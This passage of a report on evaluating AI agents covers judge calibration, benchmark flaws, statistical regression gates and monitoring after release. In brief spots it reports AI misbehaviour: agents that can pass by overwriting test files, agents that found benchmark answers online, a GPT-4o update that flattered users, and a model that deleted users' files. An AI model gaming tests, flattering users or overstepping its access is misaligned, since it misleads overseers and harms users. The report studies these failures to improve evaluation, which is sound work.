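To estimate T and F, people have to grade a sample of outputs that the judge has also graded. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 human labels to bring the uncertainty range of the corrected score under 10 points, even if the judge grades unlimited outputs. The shop's range would be wider, at roughly nine points either side of its corrected 80%, if it used their method with 100 good and 100 bad labelled examples. If the shop ignored the judge and had people grade 200 randomly chosen outputs, the margin would be under six points either side.

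For a single measurement, the shop should probably just use human graders. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. None of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough to beat human grading with the same number of labels, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The judge is worth using when the shop reuses the same 200 labels for every later version.

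That reuse assumes that T and F stay the same. If they do, the correction still works when the agent gets better or worse, as Lee and colleagues show. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about reusing one calibration across models, and adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used 164 labelled pairs to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704, lists the assumption among its limitations. Self-preference can break this assumption. After changing models, the shop should have people label some of the new version's outputs before it trusts the old T and F.

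### What reviews of agent benchmarks found

Even careful builders of public benchmarks often get these steps wrong. Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applied it to ten. The checklist covers whether an agent needs the ability being tested to pass a task (task validity), whether a passing grade means that the agent did the task (outcome validity), and whether the builders report the benchmark's weaknesses. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting.

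| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | On requests that the agent should refuse, it passes if nothing in the database changes | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, software tasks | The agent can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, graphics-chip programs | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
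| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

The τ-bench case is the closest to the shop's because it simulates customer service. The agent that did nothing beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. A shop whose test set includes many refund requests that should be refused could have the same problem, and it can easily check by running an agent that never replies. If that agent scores well, the tests need an extra condition, such as a correct explanation of the refusal.

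For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then used a language model to search the logs from several of the benchmarks, and checked by hand a sample of what it flagged. On three benchmarks, roughly 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those tasks may have failed anyway, so the share of failures caused by the environment is probably lower. In eight cases an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. They also discovered, after paying for the runs, that the instructions for one ready-made τ-bench agent included real test tasks as examples, so they discarded its results.

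Scores alone would have revealed little of this. They also treat all failures alike: an agent that declines to book a flight gets the same zero as one that books it with the wrong credit card. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* tells a similar story about an engineer, Buleandra, who was about to report a large gain for a new model. The transcripts showed that the model had a habit of limiting the size of its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared. (Arize sells tools for this kind of inspection.)

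Researchers found these faults because the benchmarks are public and influential. A firm's private test set rarely gets such scrutiny, so it may well be worse.

### What NIST's guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the individual practices. Evaluators should design a test that allows fair comparison and resembles real use at a reasonable cost, record its settings, look for bugs, and state the uncertainty of the result. They should also consider publishing results for each task as well as the average, and qualify their claims.

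The Princeton researchers' main recommendation is that NIST make reliability a theme of the whole guidance instead of an optional extra. They define a reliable agent as one that behaves consistently, copes with small changes, predicts when it is likely to fail, and does little harm when it fails. They also criticize the draft for treating repeated runs of a task largely as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They run each task five times and want repetition to be a basic requirement. Without it, they argue, nobody can distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks, which engineers can fix, from one that fails different tasks each time. They also found that grading errors in τ-bench had made agents look overconfident, because the answer key was sometimes wrong and marked down correct answers to which an agent had assigned high confidence.

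AI 800-2 mainly covers choosing and running existing benchmarks. A firm that builds its own tests may get more from the TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for developing customised assessments. Both drafts are voluntary.

### How a test set ages

A test set starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. Customers ask about products that didn't exist when the shop collected its logs. If the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, some expected answers become wrong, and an agent that answers correctly fails those tests. The OSWorld tasks broke in much the same way when outside websites changed.

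Tasks also become too easy. Once two versions both score 99%, the test set can hardly show which is better. The International Network's guide calls this saturation. The easy tasks are still worth keeping, because a sudden failure on one is a clear sign that something broke, but the shop needs harder tasks to measure improvement.

Tuning a system to its test set is hard to notice. Engineers read the failed tasks and fix the prompt for exactly those cases, so the score rises faster than the quality of the service. Testing on tasks kept from the engineers helps only while those tasks stay unseen. Even if nobody reads them, a team that tries ten prompts and keeps the one that scores best on them is partly selecting for luck. A growing gap between scores on the tuning tasks and on fresh ones is a good warning sign of overfitting. NIST has the same worry about developers in general, and PYMNTS's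 *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency now tests models on data their developers have not seen.

The remedy is a steady supply of new tasks, but scores on the new tasks can't be compared directly with old scores. The International Network's guide recommends giving every edition of a test a version number. The shop should also run its current agent on the new edition, so that the agent's next version has a fair baseline. The same steps apply when the judge model changes, since the new judge's T and F will differ from the old one's and the score can change even if the agent doesn't.

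## How regression tests decide whether a new version is worse

Suppose the online shop wants shorter replies from its support agent, so an engineer cuts a third of the prompt. Before releasing the new version, the shop runs it and the current version on the same stored tasks and compares the results. With only a few hundred tasks, chance can easily hide a drop in quality that customers would notice, or make quality appear to drop when it hasn't.

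### One change through the gate

The shop changes only the prompt and runs both versions on all 519 tasks in its test set. It could halve the cost by reusing last week's score for the current version, but if the model's provider has changed something since then, the shop would wrongly blame the prompt.

The current version passes 423 tasks (81.5%) and the new one passes 407 (78.4%). A comparison task by task shows more than these totals:

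| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current version passes | 389 | 34 |
| Current version fails | 18 | 78 |

Only the 52 tasks whose verdicts changed help decide which version is better, since the other 467 got the same verdict both times. Of the 52, 34 were regressions and 18 were gains. Statisticians use McNemar's test for such paired results. If each of the 52 tasks were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

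*The Regression Tax* (2026) applies this test to 486 office tasks to find out whether libraries of written instructions, called skills, help agents. It counts gains and regressions separately because a library that fixes many tasks can still show no clear benefit if it breaks nearly as many others.

Next, the shop applies the rule it wrote beforehand. Suppose the rule blocks any version that scores more than two points lower with a McNemar result under 5%, ships any version that scores no lower, and sends any other version to an engineer. The shorter prompt scored 3.1 points lower, so the shop blocks it. The engineer then reads the transcripts of the 34 regressions. (Anthropic defines a transcript as the complete record of a run, including tool calls and intermediate results.) If 20 of the 34 involve damaged goods, the engineer probably cut a sentence about damaged goods that the agent needed.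 The engineer restores it, and the repaired version goes through the whole gate again.

Some failures need a stricter rule than an average score. If the new version gives one customer's address to another customer, the shop should block it even if its overall score has gone up.

The comparison also assumes that the grader treats both versions alike, but an LLM judge may not. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that judges accepted more failed runs when they also read the agent's closing message, and that the increase differed between agents.

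### How many tasks a gate needs

Suppose the shorter prompt really does lower the pass rate by three points, from 81.5% to 78.5%. Whether the gate detects this depends on the standard error of the measured difference, which is the typical amount by which chance moves it. If the shop ignores the pairing and treats the two sets of results as independent samples, the standard error is

√(0.815 × 0.185 / 519 + 0.785 × 0.215 / 519) ≈ 2.5 points

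At the usual 5% level, a difference has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant. The shop would therefore need to measure a drop of almost 5 points, so it would detect the real 3-point drop less than a quarter of the time.

Pairing removes much of this noise, because a hard task is hard for both versions and an easy one is easy for both. Only the tasks that change verdict add uncertainty. If they make up 10% of the set, the standard error is about

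√(0.10 / 519) ≈ 1.4 points

The shop now detects the drop nearly 60% of the time with the same runs. That is still poor for a gate, since the shop would miss about four in ten such regressions.

The chance of detecting a real drop is called the test's power, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of paired tasks this takes. For pass/fail tasks and a small drop, it comes to roughly

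tasks needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of tasks that change verdict / drop²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. If 10% of tasks change verdict and the drop is 0.03, the shop needs about 870 tasks. Without pairing, 0.32 replaces 0.10, and the shop needs about 2,800 tasks for each version. Because the formula squares the drop, detecting a drop of 0.01 takes nine times as many tasks, or almost 8,000 even with pairing.

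Few firms will write 8,000 tasks, so most gates can't reliably detect a 1-point drop. Public leaderboards have the same problem. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between open models on four well-known tests. In all seven where the models scored within two points of each other, the test had too few questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. The test had enough questions in every comparison with a gap above five points. Pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, a smaller reduction than in the shop's example, where the two versions agree on 90% of tasks.

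There are two easy ways to miscalculate the number of tasks needed. One is to use a calculator for independent samples and then apply a standard correction for pairing. This gives half the right answer with three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala tried, for example 515 tasks instead of 1,028. The other is to count related tasks as independent. If 50 of the shop's tasks depend on the same returns rule, a version that misreads the rule can fail all 50. On a large test with 14 subjects, Kotawala found one pair of models that seemed to take only 432 questions to tell apart. The difference between them was concentrated in certain subjects, and allowing for that raised the number to 13,621, more than the whole test contained.

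### Repeated runs

If an agent passes a task 90% of the time, it has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of passing eight times in a row. A shop that uses the agent to handle the same request from eight customers is therefore more likely than not to fail at least one of them.

One of the better agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 63.5% of tasks on a typical attempt. It solved 76.2% at least once in five attempts, but only 49.1% all five times. For a coding tool whose user can try again, the 76.2% may be the useful figure. A customer who receives the wrong refund usually has no second attempt, so the shop should care more about the 49.1%. It can compare the share of tasks that each version passes on every attempt. It shouldn't require eight passes out of eight on every task, because an unchanged agent that passes a task 90% of the time would fail that requirement more than half the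 time.

The assumption that 10% of tasks change verdict also looks optimistic because an agent's results vary between identical runs. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent's score on 500 tasks typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across identical runs, which implies that two runs disagree on about 22% of tasks. If the shop's agent varied as much, the gate would need about 2,000 tasks instead of 870. It may well vary less, since it passes more tasks than theirs did and so has less room to vary. The shop can find out by running its current version twice and counting the tasks whose verdict changes.

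If it can't write more tasks, the shop can run each one several times. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each version needs for 80% power at the 5% level:

| Real difference | Steadiest agent in the study | Typical agent | Least steady agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The same method gives four runs for a 3-point drop with the typical agent. It can also test a simple rule, such as blocking any version that averages more than two points below the current one. With one run of each version, this rule would block 17% of harmless changes and catch 68% of real 3-point drops. With five runs of each, it would block about 2% and catch 85%. These numbers are consistent with Mullen and Gunderman's advice not to block a change on one noisy run, but also with blocking a change based on the average of five runs.

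These figures apply only to the 500 tasks in the set, and more runs would make the comparison more precise on those tasks without showing how the two versions handle other requests. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) met a similar limit when it measured how scores changed as a model revised its own harness, in 27 series of revisions. With its existing data, it could reliably detect an average change as small as about 6.4 points. If the runs were as noisy as those of the one harness it had tested repeatedly, unlimited repeats would lower that only to 5.9, because most of the variation lay between the series. If the runs were noisier, repeats would lower it to about 2.1. Evaluating every harness ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 extra.

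A firm should calculate the smallest difference its test can detect before it pays for the runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this, and cites an example in which collecting more answers to each question reduced that difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

### False alarms

At the 5% level, a test finds a difference in one out of every 20 changes that have no effect, and half of those false findings look like drops. A team that tests 40 harmless changes a month and blocks any that show a drop should expect one false block a month. If the team checks ten independent measures for every change, about 22% of harmless changes will show a false drop on at least one. Engineers who get used to false blocks may start to override correct ones too.

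The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of tasks needed, which would take the shop from 870 to more than 1,800. A similar increase is needed if people check the results as they arrive and stop as soon as they look bad, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

For a release gate, it is probably cheaper to rerun both versions whenever the first comparison shows a drop, because only the few flagged changes need extra runs. A harmless change would then be blocked only if it showed a drop by chance twice, which happens about once in 1,600 times. However, some real regressions will look fine the second time.

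Small drops can also add up. If ten changes in a row each lower the agent's score by half a point, a gate that compares each version only with the one before it will probably pass all ten, and the agent will end up five points worse. The shop should also compare each new version with a fixed older one, such as the version it ran at the start of the year. A comparison on 519 paired tasks would usually reveal a five-point drop.

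### Noise from the machines

The computers that run a test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks require an agent to write programs, install software and run tests. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only how strictly its servers enforced those amounts, in six steps from a hard limit to no limit.

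The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with a hard limit, partly because the servers enforcing the hard limit shut down any task that exceeded its allocation, even for a moment. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the hard limit, compared with 0.5% under no limit.

But most of the gain came from the extra resources making the test easier. When Anthropic raised the limit to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages.

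The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the models respond more slowly when demand is high, but they did not measure this.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers document and match their set-ups. The shop is looking for a drop of that size, so a gate that compares today's run with a stored score from a different server could report a change of hardware as a regression. Running both versions at the same time on the same machines avoids most of this problem, particularly if the shop alternates between versions. The shop should count infrastructure errors separately, so that it can rerun those tasks instead of failing the agent. But a new version that crashes more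 often because it uses more memory has a real fault.

For public benchmarks, Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a certain allocation and setting the shutdown limit somewhat above it. A firm testing its own product can follow a simpler standard and apply the limits the product has in use.

### Running fewer questions at Meta

Repeated, paired runs on large test sets take time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an analytics agent at Meta that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Internal analysts wrote its main test set of 519 questions, and an automated grader passes or fails each answer. One run takes about three hours. The researchers collected 574 runs from 52 days, an average of 11 a day, so runs must have overlapped.

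They asked how closely the score from a run on some of the questions could match the score from a complete run. They set up each method on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested it on the 287 from the remaining 24 days, since a firm would also have to set up a method on earlier runs and apply it to later ones.

Random sampling, the simplest of the four methods, picks new questions for each run and reports the pass rate.

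Historical caching skips questions whose verdicts have hardly varied over the past seven days and fills in their usual verdicts.

A fixed subset uses the same questions every time. She and Lin's best version starts with a model that gives every run an ability and every question a difficulty:

chance of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

After fitting this model to the old runs, they sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each. The model can also predict the verdicts on the questions left out, which slightly improves the estimate.

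Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the answers so far, as some computerised school exams do. The simple form picks the question whose outcome is hardest to predict, which is the one with a chance of a pass closest to one half. A more elaborate form models each run with several abilities instead of one, so it can represent an agent that is good at one kind of question and bad at another.

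The table gives the average error, in percentage points, compared with the score of the complete run.

| Method | About 100 questions | About 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Historical caching | 7.36 | 4.62 |
| Fixed subset, chosen by difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

The elaborate adaptive method was the most accurate, but Meta deployed fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions and let users choose the size. She and Lin explain that adaptive testing has to wait for one answer before it picks the next question, while Meta's system runs questions in parallel. They add that a fixed subset needs no extra software during the run, its workload is known beforehand, and every version answers the same questions. Using the same questions matters most for a gate, because two versions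 that answer different questions can't be compared task by task. Reducing the average error by 0.4 points probably wouldn't justify losing that comparison.

She and Lin also applied the subsets, without adjustment, to 299 runs of five other families of agents, which had different tools and harnesses. With 200 questions, the error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. Choosing the questions from a single day's 14 runs worked about as well as using four weeks of data, perhaps because the agent was changing little at the time. More complicated ways of choosing a fixed subset did worse than random sampling once the subset reached 200 questions.

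Caching did badly on scores but ranked runs quite well. Even so, it seems a poor choice for a release gate, because a question that the agent has passed all week gets an automatic pass even if the new version gets it wrong. Customers are most likely to resent these regressions, since the agent used to get the questions right.

She and Lin say in their limitations that they did not directly measure regression detection or release decisions, and they leave missed regressions, false alarms and agreement with full-test decisions to future work. This is a large gap, because average error doesn't show whether a subset would detect a regression. A subset that overstates both versions' scores by 1.4 points still gives the correct difference between them, but one that overstates the new version and understates the old one by that amount shrinks a 3-point drop to 0.2 points.

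At 200 questions, the fixed subset's ranking of the test runs had a Kendall correlation of 0.859 with the ranking from complete runs, so it put roughly 7% of pairs in the wrong order. Those were presumably pairs with similar scores, which are the kind a gate mostly compares. The complete runs are also an imperfect standard, since each is a single run with its own noise.

A smaller test has less power, even if its questions are well chosen. If the shop drew 200 tasks at random and the verdict changed on 10% of them, it would detect a 3-point drop only about a quarter of the time. Subsets therefore seem best for quick checks during development, and the full set for the release decision. She and Lin recommend running the full set periodically to check the subset, and choosing new questions after any material change to the agent.

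### When the evidence is too thin to decide

With 519 paired tasks, a gate that blocks only clear drops will ship about four in ten of the versions that are three points worse. A team could instead ship a version only if the results rule out a three-point drop, but it would then block about four in ten of the versions that are no worse. Which rule is better depends on whether a bad release or a delayed one does more harm.

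*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases. To test an agent against a fixed standard, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is above the standard and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive and the agent needs more runs. With a standard of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 or 100 runs but passes after 200.

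When comparing two versions, the method returns a fail if the difference is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the firm chose. It returns a pass only if the difference is not significant and the test had enough power to detect one. This improves on the usual practice of treating "no significant difference" as good news. The shop's 519 tasks could never produce a pass under this rule because they gave the test less than 60% power.

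The paper's proof overstates how often the method catches a drop of exactly the minimum size. Suppose the firm sets the minimum at three points and the new version is exactly three points worse. The measured drop will be less than three points about half the time, so the method can return a fail only about half the time, however many runs the firm does. This is much lower than the rate claimed in the paper. A firm can avoid the problem by setting the minimum well below the drop it most wants to catch.

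AgentAssay is also designed to make testing cheaper. A sequential test checks the evidence after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Another technique, which Bhardwaj calls behavioural fingerprinting, turns each run into a list of numbers describing features such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what the run cost. It then tests whether these numbers have shifted between versions. Bhardwaj tried the system on five models and three kinds of agent, in 7,605 runs that cost $227.

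The headline results are a 78% saving from sequential testing and 86% power from fingerprinting, compared with zero power for pass/fail testing. They are much weaker evidence than they seem, because the agents passed every run in the comparison, so pass/fail testing had no drop in pass rate to detect. The 86% is how often fingerprinting detected a change in behaviour. An agent that starts taking fewer steps may have improved, and a gate that blocked every such change would stop many good versions. Fingerprints look more useful as a signal that an engineer should read some transcripts.

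The 78% saving also reflects perfect scores. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time instead of using all 100, as expected when every run passes. An agent with a pass rate close to the limit would need more runs. The paper also reports a 100% saving for the full system, which reuses recorded runs and makes no new ones, but it states elsewhere that detecting a regression in a new version requires running it. Some of the power figures differ between the text and the tables, and Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation. The three verdicts are a sensible design, but there is no direct evidence yet that they catch regressions.

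### A gate in use for four weeks

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* includes a record of decisions about a product under development, which AgentAssay lacks. The product was a marketing assistant made up of eight cooperating agents, and the firm used it internally before launch. The test set ran every time developers merged a change into the main code, which was practical because a typical run took about seven minutes.

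The gate used five measures. It promoted a build that met all five thresholds and rejected one that fell below 70% of any threshold, a decision the paper calls a rollback. It held any other build until an engineer had looked at it.

| Measure | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept in long conversations | At least 90% | 100% throughout |
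| Response time that 95% of answers beat | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers with evidence, where the task required it | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

The gate promoted 36 of the 38 runs, rejected two and put none on hold. The rejected runs were the first two of the study, and each failed only because half of its answers that needed evidence had none. The other four measures never affected a decision, so the gate would have promoted every run without the evidence measure.

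The gate therefore blocked two builds, and most surveys of evaluation cannot show that an evaluation blocked anything. It is less clear whether either build was a regression. The study had no earlier version to compare the first run with, and the second run repeated the same fault. The paper calls both builds severe regressions and says its analysis of the separate measures confirmed this, but that analysis counts a build as a severe failure because the full gate rejected it.

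The thresholds were also too loose to catch most regressions. The assistant completed 97.9% of tasks on average, so a new version could have dropped to 80% and still passed. Similarly, under the safety rule, a build that failed three in ten safety tests would have been put on hold instead of rejected. A firm needs fixed thresholds to guarantee a minimum standard, but to find out whether a new version is worse than the last one, it has to compare the two.

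This study could not have made that comparison reliably because the test set kept changing. It grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, and some runs used smaller sets of 13, 50 or 83. Task success fell over the four weeks, and the trend was too strong to attribute to chance. The paper attributes the decline to harder tests, which is plausible, but says that only an experiment with a fixed test set could show whether harder tests or a worse assistant caused it.

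To check the gate's verdicts, two people who hadn't helped write the paper judged 60 test cases without seeing its grades. They agreed with each other on 83% of cases, but with the gate on only 67% and 63% (kappas of 0.17 and zero). Some of this disagreement is harmless, because 16 of the gate's 20 failures were for slow responses, which a person reading only the text can't detect.

An LLM judge graded the same 60 cases, and its disagreements with the gate are more worrying. It rejected nine of the 40 answers the gate had passed, for faults such as text that broke off early and invented product features. The judge may have been wrong about some of the nine.

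## How systems are monitored after release, and what the tests missed

A release gate tests only the requests that someone thought to store. After release, the shop's support agent handles messages from customers who write in another language, return to a conversation the next day, or ask about a product that went on sale that morning. Online evaluation can catch faults in these conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI use it in addition to extensive testing before release, and each has published accounts of faults that got past both kinds of evaluation.

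### The parts of online evaluation

The simplest method is to grade a random sample of conversations. Suppose the shop's staff read 300 and find no failures. If the agent really failed in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean sample therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1%. An agent that handles 20,000 conversations a month could still fail 200 customers. To lower the limit to 0.1%, staff would have to read about 3,000 conversations without finding a failure.

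Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but severe faults. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), said the deletions happened most often when people ran the coding tool Codex with full access and no sandbox, a restricted area that limits what a program can touch. Sottiaux explained that the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while setting up a temporary folder. A reviewer reading 300 random sessions would almost certainly have missed these deletions.

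With LLM judges, a firm can grade every output instead of a sample. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix checks the short messages that tell members why it recommends a title. Judges grade every message before any member sees it, and they graded hundreds of thousands a week during the company's experiments. A message that fails goes back to the model that wrote it, along with the judge's reason. Netflix drops it if it still fails after three retries.

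People also rate about 300 messages a week, and Netflix compares their ratings with the judges'. If agreement falls too far, software revises the judges' criteria, and a person reviews the revision before it takes effect. Kong and colleagues say that a lasting fall in the share of messages that pass on the first attempt points to a problem with the model that writes the messages rather than with the judges.

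Gradual rollout limits the harm a bad version can do. The firm gives the new version, called a canary, to a small share of users while the old version serves the rest. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5% to 10% of traffic, watching errors, delays and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back at once if quality drops. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes a similar scheme with automatic rollback. These recommendations don't show how many faults a canary catches.

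Netflix ran a five-week A/B test of its messages on tens of millions of members. Members who saw the messages watched more titles that were new to them than members who saw none, and more of their browsing ended in playing something. The result supports showing the messages, but the test didn't measure how much the judges contributed, because no group saw messages that the judges hadn't checked.

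Alerts connect monitoring to a decision. In the design that *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes, software suspends a model when its score falls below a set threshold, and the model stays suspended until a new evaluation. An alert on the average score can easily miss a serious fault, however. If a fault lowers the success rate by 20 points in 5% of sessions, the average moves by only

0.05 × 20 = 1 point

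Suppose the agent normally succeeds 80% of the time. To detect that 1-point drop reliably, the shop would need about 26,000 graded conversations from each version. If it compared only the affected kind of conversation, it would need about 80 from each. The shop should therefore also track results by language, type of request and age of the conversation. The extra comparisons will cause more false alarms, and they help only if one of the groups matches the fault.

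Rolling back is simple if the old version is ready to run. It stops new mistakes, but the shop won't get back refunds the agent has already paid.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually specific about the evidence the company had before launch.

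The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, although they did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

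The numbers were favourable but the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. Its account describes this as the company's decision without naming a person or committee, so outsiders can't tell who had the authority to overrule the testers.

A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the A/B test also counted. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well on a test of approval, and more users would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, in a shorter account titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

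The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI needed a weekend with the update fully released to see the problem, so a 48-hour canary on 5% of users might well have ended before the company noticed it.

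OpenAI also changed its launch process. Its safety tests could already block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The company promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

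The most important change is that an expert's unease can now block a release. How much unease that takes is still a matter of judgement.

### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

Anthropic published its account of the Claude Code problems on 23 April 2026, after more than a month of complaints. It traced the problems to three separate changes.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Purpose | What users got |
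|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | A tool that seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to a session | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Length limits added to the prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Worse code |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made results slightly worse and waits much shorter on most tasks. The company considered this a good trade and lowered the default to medium, but users soon complained. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and the company eventually restored the higher one. The tests had measured the loss in quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind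 it.

The change to idle sessions contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can refer to why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, and the model kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster.

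This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, which Anthropic called a corner case. Willison estimated spending more time in such sessions than in fresh ones, and had 11 of them open when writing about the postmortem. One heavy user can't show how common this is, but a customer can routinely work in conditions that a test team considers rare.

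Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning and hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic's plan to have more staff use the public build is sensible, but it would not necessarily have exposed this bug. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

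The new prompt set limits of 25 words between tool calls and, unless a task needed more, 100 words in the final response. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no regression in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a wider range of tests. On one test, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both 3% lower, so Anthropic withdrew the limits.

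InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports a 3% drop in quality, which overstates the evidence. The figure comes from one evaluation, which Anthropic did not name, out of a set of unstated size. The drop could therefore be due to chance, although that is less likely because two models showed the same drop.

Anthropic began investigating user reports of problems in early March, but found them hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff could reproduce the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the result looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posted reproducible examples online. InfoQ also describes an audit of 6,852 session files by a user, Stella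 Laurenzo, which found that Claude Code had become quicker to edit code before researching it. That fits Anthropic's explanation, though the company's postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, to keep testing the effect of individual lines, and to make prompt changes easier to review. It also promised a gradual rollout and a soak period (limited use before full release) for any change that might make the tool less intelligent. InfoQ quoted a critic who wanted users to be told whenever the prompt changes, because published benchmark scores apply to an older version. Anthropic said it would explain product decisions in more depth, which is less than the critic wanted.

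### Changes the deployer does not control

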